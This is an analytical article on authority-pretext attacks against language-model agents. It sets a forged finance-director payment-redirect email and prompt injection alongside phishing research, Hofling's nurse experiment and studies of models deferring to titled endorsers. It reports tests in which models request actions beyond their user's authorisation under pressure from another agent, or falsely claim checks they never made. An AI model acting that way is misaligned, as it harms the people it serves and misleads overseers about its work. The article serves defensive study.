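# Authority pretexting attacks on language model agents, and what phishing research offers against them

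## What an authority pretext is, and what an agent can check

An authority pretext is a false story in which a stranger claims the authority of a manager, an expert or an institution so that someone will believe the story or act on it. Fraudsters have long used such stories on people, and they can now also use them on language model agents, which are language models that can read messages and records and take actions through software tools. If a company gives an agent access to its inbox and payment system, a message that once had to deceive a clerk may only have to deceive the agent.

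### Phishing, pretexting and business email compromise

Security specialists classify authority pretexts as social engineering, the practice of attacking a system by tricking whoever operates it. The best-known kind of social engineering is phishing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions of phishing in its glossary, and most describe an attacker who poses online as a reputable business or person to obtain sensitive data, such as bank account numbers.

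*CAPEC-407*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack patterns, describes pretexting as inventing a scenario and taking on an identity or role to get information or an action out of a target. The pretext is the invented identity and situation. VERIS, a shared vocabulary that security teams use to record incidents, defines pretexting more narrowly, as a dialogue built on an invented scenario that, unlike phishing, transfers no data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces this definition in *action.social.variety.Pretexting*, which gives a changed bank account as an example. MITRE's wider definition suits agents better because an attacker may use the same false story to get a payment, a confidential file or just a wrong answer.

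The choice of definition also affects the statistics. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which uses VERIS, puts pretexting at 6% of breaches and phishing at 16%. But Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if it disclosed data to an unauthorised party. A clerk who pays a forged invoice may not disclose any data, so the 6% probably leaves out many successful pretexts.

The FBI counts those payments separately, under business email compromise. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines this as a scam targeting people and firms that work with suppliers or regularly pay by wire. Criminals take over email accounts or other channels, such as phone numbers and virtual meetings, and use them to bring about unauthorised transfers. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of it in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. Phishing and spoofing (forged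 sender details) drew 191,561 complaints, with an average loss of about $1,100. The FBI files each complaint under a single crime type, so these figures cannot show how often a phishing email was the first step in a larger theft.

### A change of bank account

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The company has one bank account on record for a supplier whose $40,000 invoice is waiting. An email then arrives under the finance director's name, saying that the supplier has changed banks, giving the new account and adding that payment is due today. This kind of fraud is common. *Business Email Compromise*, a page for victims from Prince George's County, Maryland, lists urgent transfer requests from fake executives and new bank details from fake vendors among its common examples.

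The model receives all this through its context window, the text it can use when producing its next output. Software around the model puts the company's standing instructions, the task, the supplier record and the email into the window. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, such as paying a given sum into a given account. Software outside the model carries out the call and adds the result to the window, and the cycle repeats.

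The account number in the supplier record is a source-grounded fact, meaning the agent can read it in a document the company provided rather than recall it from training. Such a fact can still be wrong, for example if the supplier has changed banks and the record is out of date.

In contrast to the record, the email contains cues, which *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) describes as features that invite a particular judgement about a source, a claim or a request. An authority cue suggests that the sender or origin deserves deference. The words "finance director" are a title cue, which is a stated rank or profession. Letterhead, or a layout that looks like output from the accounts system, would be an institutional cue, which is a setting or format that suggests official origin. "Due today" is an urgency cue, which is a stated deadline or threatened loss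 that discourages delay. A deadline gives the sender no authority, but it leaves less time to check.

Verification means checking a claim against something its sender does not control. How far an agent can go depends on its tools. With a well-equipped one, the supplier case looks like this:

| Part of the email | What the agent can read | What it can check | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
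| The sender | Name, title and email address | Whether the address belongs to the company's domain; whether the request came through a logged-in account | Who was at the keyboard |
| The new bank account | The old number in the record and the new one in the email | The supplier's answer, through contact details already on file | Whether the person who answers is honest and well informed |
| The deadline | "Due today" | The due date on the invoice and the terms of the contract | Why the sender is in a hurry |
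| The right to order the change | Any payment policy in its instructions | Whether the director's role covers changes to supplier records | Approvals that no system recorded |

Some of these checks catch less than they seem to. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* recommends confirming that an email's domain belongs to the business it claims to come from, and shows how a forger can alter a character in the name. Comparing the domains carefully exposes that forgery, but not a message from a criminal who has broken into the director's real mailbox. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) says the scam frequently works this way, and advises businesses to verify changes in account information through secondary channels. Out-of-band confirmation does this through a channel chosen independently of the message. Calling a phone number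 printed in the email would not qualify, because the sender chose the number.

It also helps if the record notes where each piece of information came from and whether anyone has checked it. One account number might be marked "confirmed by phone with the supplier in March" and another "copied from an email, unchecked". Without these notes, an agent has little reason to trust one number over the other.

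### Prompt injection and sycophancy

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent departs from its task. This works because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The model receives a sentence in a supplier's invoice as the same sort of text as a sentence in the company's own instructions.

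An authority pretext can be an open request. The false finance director uses a channel where the agent expects requests, and lies about who is asking and why. Some pretexts contain no instruction at all. A forged hospital note may only state the wrong blood type, from which the agent draws its own conclusion. An invisible instruction in an invoice to redirect the payment is prompt injection without a pretext. If the hidden text also claims that the finance department has approved the change, the attack is both.

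Security writers disagree about whether prompt injection is a kind of social engineering. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says it is. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) puts indirect prompt injection among one-way attacks from outside, and social engineering among threats that arise from an agent's exchanges with others. Boots allows one message to be both. The separation is worth keeping in experiments, and *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds it into its definition of social engineering against agents by limiting the attacker to outside messages.

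The distinction also matters for defence. A model that never mistook data for instructions would ignore the invisible text in the invoice, but it could still believe the forged hospital note or obey the false director, whose request looks like one it ought to obey. In practice, attackers mix the methods. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filters placed in front of an agent do not usually catch the fully developed ones. According to OpenAI, spotting these becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

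Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. The user doesn't need a false identity and may be honestly mistaken. If an accountant at the company tells the agent that the supplier surely uses the new account, and the agent disregards the record to be agreeable, no one has attacked it. Sycophancy and deference to authority are hard to tell apart when the user also states a rank. A model that gives way to "I am a physician, and the answer is B" may be yielding to the title or merely to the contradiction. Researchers can separate the two only by testing the same contradiction with and without the title. Boots applies this principle to agent-to-agent tests by changing the cue while keeping the evidence, the requested action and the actual permissions fixed.

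### How much a title is worth

An agent is often right to defer to authority, but it is a mistake to do so when nobody has verified that authority. The finance director knows things that the agent does not, and has the right to give it orders. An agent that demanded proof of everything would be useless, and one that never let a message override a record would keep paying into closed accounts.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, shows how much deference a cue has earned:

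posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a request is genuine before the agent considers the cue. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if the request is genuine, divided by the probability of seeing it if the request is false.

As an invented example, suppose that one in five emails asking this company to redirect a supplier's payment is genuine, which gives prior odds of 1 to 4. The real finance director signs with the title 95% of the time, and so does an impostor. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the probability that the request is genuine is still 20%. A more senior title, such as "chief executive", would be no more informative, because an impostor can type it just as easily.

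Urgency can make things worse. If one genuine change in ten comes with a same-day deadline, against half of the false ones, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The odds fall to 1 to 20, and the probability to just under 5%. (Multiplying the ratios of several cues in this way assumes that, among genuine requests and among false ones, each cue turns up independently of the others.)

Suppose the same request instead arrives through the company's payment system, from the finance director's logged-in account. If 90% of the director's genuine requests come this way, and an impostor manages it 1% of the time, for instance with a stolen password, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Odds of 1 to 4 that the request is genuine become 22.5 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The title now carries weight because the login makes it hard to fake, and it would lose that weight if passwords leaked.

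Even so, the login is evidence only about who is communicating. Boots separates that question from what evidence supports the claim and whether the user has permitted the action. A genuine finance director may have been fooled by a forged letter from the supplier. If a real director is right about changes to a supplier's account 95% of the time, and an impostor never is, the probability that the supplier has really moved its account is about 0.96 × 0.95, or 91%, which is odds of about 10 to 1.

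Whether odds of 10 to 1 are good enough depends on the stakes. The agent should pay at once if the odds that the claim is true exceed the loss from a wrong payment divided by the cost of waiting. If a wrong payment would lose $40,000 and a day's delay would cost $200, the agent needs odds above 200 to 1, so it should confirm the account with the supplier first. For a $300 courier bill where delay would cost $100, the threshold is 3 to 1, and the agent could reasonably pay on a logged-in director's claim alone.

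### False statements and harmful actions

A successful pretext can lead an agent to state something false, such as telling a colleague that the supplier's account has changed, or to take a harmful action, such as sending the $40,000. A harmful execution is a completed tool call that does what the attacker wanted. A legitimate execution is the correct completion of a comparable genuine request, which testers measure to see how much legitimate work a defence prevents. An agent that refuses every change of account will never make this fraudulent payment, but it will also fail suppliers who really have changed banks.

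An agent may believe the false director and still move no money, because it has no payment tool or because a permission check blocks the call. It may also describe the evidence correctly and still act wrongly. Boots found something close to the second case in tests of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two fictional briefing tasks in which another agent asked the model to go beyond what its user had authorised. The model requested the unauthorised action in 43.3% of cases, and in 96.7% when the other agent also cited a limited earlier agreement as a reason to comply, although it kept to decisions that the evidence supported. The other agent appealed to obligation rather than rank, and results from a model this small may not apply to the strongest ones. The percentages count attempts rather than completed harm, because Boots scores requests separately from executions.

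Agents also make false statements about their own actions, such as reporting a phone call they never made, and He and colleagues count these statements separately from actual losses. A manager who reads a false "I have confirmed this with the supplier" may then approve the payment.

A false statement most easily turns into a harmful action through the supplier record. If the agent enters the fraudster's account number there, no money has moved yet. But the next agent to open the record will take the number as a sourced fact, with no title or deadline attached to arouse suspicion, and will routinely pay that account.

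## Nurses and employees given orders by unknown superiors

Researchers tested how people respond to false orders from strangers long before anyone could send such orders to software. In the best-known experiment, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a man claiming to be a doctor telephoned hospital nurses and ordered them to give a patient an overdose of a drug. The nurses could see from the drug's label that the order exceeded the maximum dose.

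### The telephoned overdose

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a caller rang 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and introduced himself as Dr Smith of the psychiatry department. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The maximum daily dose on the label was 10 mg, but he told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

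The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each trial before any reached a patient. The observer stepped in when the nurse approached the patient with the pills or began to contact another professional, or after ten minutes if neither happened. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses had begun to comply by the time they were stopped. Only one nurse asked who Smith was and why he was on the ward.

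The nurses had several grounds for refusing. Hospital rules did not allow staff to give medication on a telephoned instruction, Astroten was not on the ward's stock list, and the nurses could not confirm that the caller was a doctor. The dose was also twice the maximum on the box, which took no specialist knowledge to see.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. All 21 students and 10 of the 12 graduate nurses said they would refuse. Several of the investigators had not expected many nurses to comply either, according to an article from JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos. The two groups of nurses are not strictly comparable, because the questionnaire respondents were mostly students and faced no caller, and people tend to give flattering answers about themselves. Still, anyone relying on the questionnaire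 would have expected about 6% of nurses to comply, when 95% did.

### The label as a source-grounded fact

The label plays much the same role as the supplier record in the payment example. It was a source-grounded fact, available when the decision was made, and the caller could not control it. The competing cues were a title ("Dr"), an institution (a named hospital department) and urgency (the hurry).

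Unlike the false finance director, who claims that the record is out of date, Smith never disputed the label. A nurse could believe both the label and the doctor by assuming he had a reason to exceed the usual maximum.

About half of the nurses who complied seem to have reasoned in this way. In interviews within about half an hour of the call, they said they had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The other half said they had not noticed that it was an overdose. Hindsight may have affected both groups' answers. An agent could also fail in either way, by answering without using the record in its context window or by citing the record correctly and then deferring to the title. A reminder to read the label might have helped the nurses who overlooked it, but probably not the ones who had read it and trusted the doctor more.

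The nurses had some reason to defer. They told the interviewers that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. On a ward like that, most callers who claim to be doctors probably are, so the prior odds that Smith was genuine were good. But even a genuine doctor can get a dose wrong, and Smith had promised to be there in ten minutes, so the nurses could have waited for him. His hurry made a delay seem harmful, but it was not evidence about the patient's condition.

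Hofling's team used the same script for every nurse, so their results can't show whether the title, the hurry or the habit of taking telephone orders contributed most to the nurses' compliance. Other obedience research gives some reason to think that apparent legitimacy, which an impostor can easily fake with a title or a uniform, matters in its own right. Simply Psychology describes a 1974 study in which Leonard Bickman found that people obeyed a uniformed guard more readily than a civilian, whether or not anyone was watching.

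The other main evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's laboratory experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. They coded each version on 14 properties and found that eight affected obedience, including the experimenter's legitimacy, directiveness and distance from the participant. Comparing versions gives better evidence about separate factors than a single uniform script can, although the researchers coded the versions after the fact and many versions had few participants.

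### A familiar drug and colleagues to ask

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the telephone experiment under conditions closer to normal hospital practice. Their caller used the name of a physician the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give it.

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in compliance from 21 of 22 nurses to 2 of 18, even with samples this small. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to nearly 100% for Hofling's nurses, and from about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. Rank and Jacobson made three changes at once, so it is hard to say which one mattered.

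JoVE attributes the result to the opportunity to discuss the decision with others, which is plausible, but the results fit other explanations equally well. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise a dangerous dose without the label, and is less likely to overlook the number. The known name is the least obvious explanation, because it would normally make the caller more believable and so raise compliance, unless the nurses found it easier to question a doctor they knew.

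For an agent, a familiar drug is like a fact that the model can both read in a record and recall from training, and a colleague is like a second source that the caller does not control. Astroten is more like a supplier's bank account number, because the model can check the caller's claim only against the record.

A later simulation suggests that having colleagues nearby is not enough to stop staff following a wrong order. In Delaloye and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Simply Psychology, an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug, and 24 followed it. Teams were more likely to comply if their members challenged one another poorly or if the "physician" acted more hierarchically, though these are only associations. In another simulation, by Violato and colleagues (2022), 21 of 59 health-profession students did not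 directly challenge a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Checking the senior's identity would not have prevented these failures, because the orders and actions would have been just as wrong coming from a genuine physician.

Nurses' sense of responsibility may also affect whether they obey. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking them to recall the last time they had carried out or refused an order that they thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, the nurses who had refused felt more personally responsible. That would fit Hofling's study, where Smith's promise to sign the authorisation himself made the dose look like his responsibility. But the link is tentative, because nobody asked Hofling's nurses about responsibility, and refusing an order may have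 led nurses to remember feeling more responsible than they had at the time.

### Authority and urgency in phishing emails

Phishing researchers can study single cues more closely because they can send or show the same message to many people. The acts they study, such as clicking a link, also take less deference than giving a patient twice the maximum dose.

Companies often send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails, mainly to train them. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, studied persuasion using simulated emails sent to a large workforce. They coded the emails for authority and urgency and compared these codes with employees' clicks. Raywood Burke, in *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, cites their work and three other studies as evidence that the more successful phishing emails tend to include signs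 of authority, urgency or scarcity.

Coding has the advantage that employees see the emails in their own inboxes during ordinary work, but emails with an authority cue may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, one email might announce a new holiday policy under the head of personnel's name, while another offers a discount on printer paper with no name at all. If more people click on the first, the reason may be the title or a greater interest in holidays. A larger workforce would make the click rate for each email more precise, but it would not show which explanation is right, because there would still be only two emails.

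Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015), in *Breaching the Human Firewall*, instead wrote the cues into the emails. They started from psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. People comply more readily if they owe the other person a favour (reciprocation), have already committed themselves (consistency), like whoever is asking (liking), know that others have complied (social proof), are offered something limited (scarcity), or receive the request from a respected authority (authority). The researchers tested only social proof, scarcity and authority, because the other three depend more on an existing relationship. Scarcity is the closest of these to urgency, but it is broader because it covers limited places on a course as well as limited time to reply.

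A group of 121 students at a South Australian university each judged the same 12 emails. Four were genuine, four were ordinary phishing and four were spear-phishing, which is tailored to its target. Within each group of four, one email appealed to authority, one to scarcity, one to social proof and one to none of these. The spear-phishing emails matched the genuine ones in everything except the link. The researchers did not announce that the experiment was about phishing, but they told the students, aloud and in writing, that hovering over a link would show its real destination. The students then rated on a five-point scale whether it was okay to click the link in each email.

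The link's destination in the spear-phishing email was this design's equivalent of the drug label. It was the only useful fact, because the email's title and wording were the same as those in the genuine email. The destination was obviously unrelated to the email's subject, and the students knew how to read it.

Most of them did not use it. The students judged the link safe in 77% of genuine emails and in 71% of spear-phishing emails. A verdict of "safe" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.77 / 0.71, or about 1.08, which made it almost worthless as evidence that an email was genuine. Nearly half of the students (45%) judged none of the spear-phishing links unsafe. They did better with ordinary phishing, where they judged 37% of the links safe.

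Authority produced the highest average safety rating, 0.32 points above scarcity and 0.33 above social proof. Both differences were statistically significant. Its lead over the emails with no persuasion phrases was only 0.20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from –0.02 to 0.42, so Butavicius and colleagues did not show that authority worked better than a plain request. That comparison matters more than the other two for judging what a title adds to a false message.

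These ratings combine genuine and fraudulent emails. Butavicius and colleagues therefore also calculated how well the students could tell the two apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Persuasion in the email | Genuine or spear-phishing | Genuine or ordinary phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Scarcity | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Social proof | 0.67 | 0.90 |
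| None | 0.59 | 0.67 |

With spear-phishing, the students did no better than guessing when the email appealed to authority, and practically as badly when it appealed to scarcity. With ordinary phishing, they did worst on emails that contained no persuasion at all, and on average they rated the links in those emails safer than the links in emails with any of the three cues. Butavicius and colleagues suggest that the students may have seen so many crude appeals that they had learned to resist them, or that an appeal to authority without convincing context may itself have aroused suspicion. On either explanation, a title helps a message that already fits the reader's situation but can make other messages less convincing.

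The students also took a short test of how impulsively they made decisions. Less impulsive students gave the fraudulent links lower safety ratings (the rank correlation was –0.23 for spear-phishing and –0.30 for ordinary phishing), but ratings for genuine emails showed no such relationship. The correlations are modest, but they suggest that some of the students' errors, like those of the nurses who overlooked the label, came from failing to check rather than from trusting the sender too much.

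### Why the phishing studies disagree

Other studies contradict the ranking found by Butavicius and colleagues, who discuss two earlier experiments that tested Cialdini's principles by sending deceptive emails to people's normal inboxes. Halevi and colleagues (2015) found authority the most influential technique, while Wright and colleagues (2014) found it the least influential. Raywood Burke cites De Bona and Paci (2020) as finding urgency more effective than authority.

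Some of this conflict comes from confusing how often attackers use a technique with how well it works. Raywood Burke contrasts the result on urgency with the belief that authority is the most successful method, and cites a 2014 thesis by Akbar as a source for that belief. According to Butavicius and colleagues, Akbar surveyed phishing emails from late 2013 and found that authority was the most common technique, followed closely by scarcity. Criminals may favour authority because it works, or because it is easy to write.

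Results also depend on what researchers measure. A click in a real inbox is actual behaviour, but an employee who doesn't click may have recognised the fraud or may never have opened the email. Because such experiments send only fraudulent messages, they also cannot show whether a cautious employee would have ignored genuine ones. Butavicius and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a laboratory, but their students had nothing at stake and had been told to treat the emails as relevant to them. Halevi's team and Wright's both used real inboxes, so this difference in method cannot explain their disagreement, which may come from differences in their emails or recipients.

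Even in their controlled experiment, Butavicius and colleagues used only one email for each combination of type and cue, so anything peculiar to the authority email, such as its topic, could be mistaken for an effect of authority. They also gave that email both a senior sender and more authoritative language, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Cues also tend to appear together, both in experiments and in real fraud. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), a laboratory study, the authority message comes from a supposed chief financial officer who urgently wants the recipient to open an attached report and confirm its status the same day. The fear message comes from "PayPal" and the greed message from "Amazon". If people trust the authority message most, the reason could be the title, the deadline, the attachment or the topic. To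 isolate the effect of the title, researchers would need to send the same request from both a chief financial officer and a junior accountant, with and without the deadline. They would also need to repeat this with many different requests, so that the result didn't depend on a single email.

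## Experts' titles attached to wrong answers

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tests whether language models are more likely to adopt a wrong answer when someone of higher rank endorses it. Such a test is hard to run on nurses or office workers but easy to run on models, which can answer the same exam question many times, with a different title for the endorser each time, without remembering earlier attempts.

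### The same hint from a student and a physician

The researchers gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, covering algebra (AQuA-RAT), law (LEXam) and medicine (MedMCQA and MedQA). After each question they added one line saying, without giving reasons, that a person of a certain rank thought a certain option was right.

Each field had four ranks. In medicine they were first-year medical student, third-year medical student, chief medical resident and board-certified physician. Each model answered every question nine times: once with no endorsement, once with each rank endorsing the correct option, and once with each rank endorsing a wrong one.

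Mammen and colleagues used three measures. The change in accuracy is simply

ΔAcc = accuracy with the endorsement − accuracy without it

The change in entropy, ΔH, shows whether the endorsement made the model more or less certain. Entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to option i. It is highest when the model finds all the options equally likely, and zero when it puts all its probability on one. A negative ΔH therefore means more confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The robustness rate is the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the endorsement.

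Their clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on MedQA. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and 8 billion is small.) Without any endorsement, it answered 54.3% of the questions correctly. Wrong endorsements had these effects:

| Who endorsed the wrong option | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy | Change in entropy | Robustness rate |
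|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −0.019 | 52.4% | +0.131 | 0.800 |
| Third-year medical student | −0.033 | 51.0% | +0.110 | 0.797 |
| Chief medical resident | −0.093 | 45.0% | +0.109 | 0.758 |
| Board-certified physician | −0.356 | 18.7% | −0.261 | 0.386 |

With the physician's endorsement, the model did worse than random guessing among four options. Most of the drop in accuracy came at the last step, so the model may have responded more to the difference between doctors in training and a fully qualified one than to a gradual scale of expertise. The three lower ranks made the model less confident, and only the physician made it more confident. ΔH averages over right and wrong answers, but since more than 80% of the answers were wrong with the physician's endorsement, the model must have been confident in many of its errors.

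Accuracy rose to 92.4% when a physician endorsed the correct answer, but fell to 41.6% when a first-year student did. The model scored higher, at 52.4%, when the same student endorsed a wrong answer, so it seems to have moved away from whatever option the student named. Two of Google's Gemma models showed a weaker form of this effect. A speaker's low rank can therefore make a model less likely to accept a true statement.

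### Exceptions to the gradient

Several models became more accurate when someone endorsed a wrong answer. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on the algebra questions rose by 0.185 when a high-school pupil endorsed the wrong answer and by 0.114 when a professor did. On MedQA, its accuracy rose by 0.181 with a first-year student's endorsement but fell by 0.063 with a physician's. In both cases, the model was less accurate with higher-ranked endorsers than with lower-ranked ones, but most of the false hints still left it more accurate than no hint did.

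The scoring method may explain this. Mammen and colleagues read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the models write anything. Phi-4 scored only 27.2% on MedQA without a hint, barely better than guessing, and many of the wrong hints improved its score. A model that isn't ready to reply with a single letter may do better after any line that mentions one. The method also kept the four reasoning models from reasoning, so their results don't show how they would respond to titles in normal use.

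Accuracy also did not always fall further when the endorser had a higher rank. On law questions, Gemma-3-12B lost more accuracy when a third-year law student endorsed a wrong answer (0.254) than when a law clerk did (0.215). For LLaMA-3.1-8B on algebra, the paper lists identical accuracy changes for right and wrong endorsements from an undergraduate, a graduate student and a professor. Either the choice of endorsed option did not affect the model's accuracy, or the table contains an error.

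### When deferring is reasonable

Mammen and colleagues call the gradient a bias, but an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that gets barely half of its medical questions right ought to take a physician seriously. Bayes' rule shows how seriously. As an invented example, suppose a model gives its preferred option a probability of 54% and divides the rest equally among the other three, or about 15.3% each. A physician who gets 80% of such questions right, and whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options, endorses one of those three. The odds in favour of the physician's option are then

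(0.153 × 0.80) / (0.54 × 0.067) ≈ 3.4

so the model should switch. If the endorser is a student who gets only 35% of the questions right, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the model's own answer, and it should stay put. A well-calibrated model would therefore show a gradient. It would even become more confident after the switch, because the physician's option now has a probability of about 68%.

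The result is different when the model can read the answer in a reliable record. If it gives that answer a probability of 99%, the same physician's disagreement still leaves odds of about 25 to 1 in favour of the record. Models answer exam questions from memory, so these questions are a poor guide to how often an agent should or would abandon a patient's chart or a supplier's account number.

The example also assumes that the physician is real. The prompts didn't verify the titles, and a model that allowed for impostors would give the titles less weight. But the prompts gave no reason to suspect an impostor. The average results also can't show whether the models deferred mainly on questions they were unsure about, as they should have.

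### Looking for the lost answer inside the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Mammen and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to expertise. They took about 30 questions per field and wrote correct answers in different styles, from a school pupil's to a professor's, without stating any rank. They then calculated

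v = average activations for expert-style answers − average activations for novice-style answers

This is a steering vector, which researchers can add to or subtract from the model's activations as it runs to strengthen or weaken whatever the vector represents. Subtracting it brought accuracy on MedMCQA back towards the baseline when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, and adding it made low-ranked endorsers more persuasive. Since the vector came from style alone, titles and expert-sounding prose probably affect the model in partly the same way, so an impostor might gain some of the benefit of a title just by writing like an expert. However, the researchers report the recovery only for wrong endorsements, and the same subtraction could make a model ignore physicians who are right.

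Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tried to find the point at which a wrong answer replaces the correct one. They tested three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on MedQA. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint attributed to a physician cut accuracy to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B.

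They then applied the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into an answer as if that layer were the last. The hint had no measurable effect in the early layers. The hinted option took a lasting lead at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen.

Joswin and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the correct option from a model's activations recorded without a hint. On the questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Where Gemma resisted the hint, the probes remained accurate. The researchers concluded that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's internal representations.

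Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. When a model answers correctly, the correct option is also the one it is about to choose, so the probes may have learned to detect the choice. After the hint changed the choice, a probe that detects the choice would select the hinted option and score close to zero, even if the activations still encoded the correct answer elsewhere. A fairer test would train new probes on activations recorded with the hint.

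One example from Joswin and colleagues suggests that a model can still know the relevant facts when it follows an expert's wrong answer. They asked Gemma to reason step by step about a patient with a dangerous complication of diabetes. Gemma correctly worked out that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high. This resembles the nurses who read the label on the Astroten box and trusted the doctor anyway. In another example, Qwen changed its medical reasoning to fit the hint and attributed a newborn's caramel-smelling nappies to the wrong metabolic disease. Joswin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either failure is.

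The two studies share two authors but suggest different conclusions about steering. Joswin and colleagues measured how the physician's hint changed the model's activations on each question. Adding that change back without the hint reproduced 63–82% of the switched answers. Adding the average change across all questions had almost no effect, so the researchers inferred that there is no general "trust more" vector to remove. But the average mixes hints for A with hints for B, C and D, so it can hardly push the model toward a particular option.

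Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, fitted an average vector to trivia questions. After they removed it from Qwen3.5-27B, the model agreed with wrong answers from a supposedly verified source 5.2% of the time, down from 42.7%. The effect was smaller in three other models and almost absent in Gemma-4, so any defence built on this method would need testing on each model.

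### Titles that users claim for themselves

In the experiments by Mammen's and Joswin's teams, the title belongs to a third party. An impostor more often claims the title personally, as in "I am the finance director", and the evidence on such claims is less consistent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects in *When Truth Is Overridden*. When a user stated a wrong belief, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Presenting the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced student of a subject made a difference of at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, and the models' activations for the three levels largely overlapped.

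Joswin and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in design. They argue that Wang's team described general competence rather than recognised credentials, often paired an expert with a question from another field, and used first-person claims, which a model may discount because anyone can make them. The first point is only partly right, since one of the advanced users was a professor of computer science. The point about first-person claims fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that models agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe". The mismatch between expert and question is the most convincing explanation, because a statistician's title is weak evidence about quantum computing. Neither team varied these features one at a time.

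Tests on newer models also suggest that a title may add little to a plain contradiction. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. In a single exchange, a bare statement of the wrong answer swayed the models' reasoning more than an appeal to authority did. The bare statement swayed Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 31% of the time and GPT-5.4-Mini 79%.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave way to authority pressure in 16.8% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 15.3%. The paper compares these rates with those for other kinds of pressure, such as emotional appeals, but not with the rate for a contradiction made without a title, so they can't show how much the title contributed. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, a user's claim of expertise had less effect on most models than a note attributed to a verified source, and Gemini-3.1-Pro gave way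 to neither.

### Titles against a patient's record

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) gave each model a patient's hospital record and asked a simple question that the record answered, such as which department was treating the patient. The user then contradicted the record five times, more and more insistently, and in the last message attributed the false claim to a doctor named in the record.

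In the series that tested for sycophancy, all 11 unmodified open models listed at 31 billion parameters or fewer had given way on every record by the end. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held firm on all ten records, and GPT-5.6 Sol held firm on eight. Most of the evidence on titles comes from 8-billion-parameter models, so given this gap between small and large models, it probably exaggerates the problem for the strongest ones.

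The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the title itself, because the doctor always came last. Nine of the 11 smaller models had abandoned every record before the doctor came up. GPT-5.6 Sol yielded only when the doctor came up, but either the doctor's name or a fifth round of pressure could have caused that. Ten records is also a small sample, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

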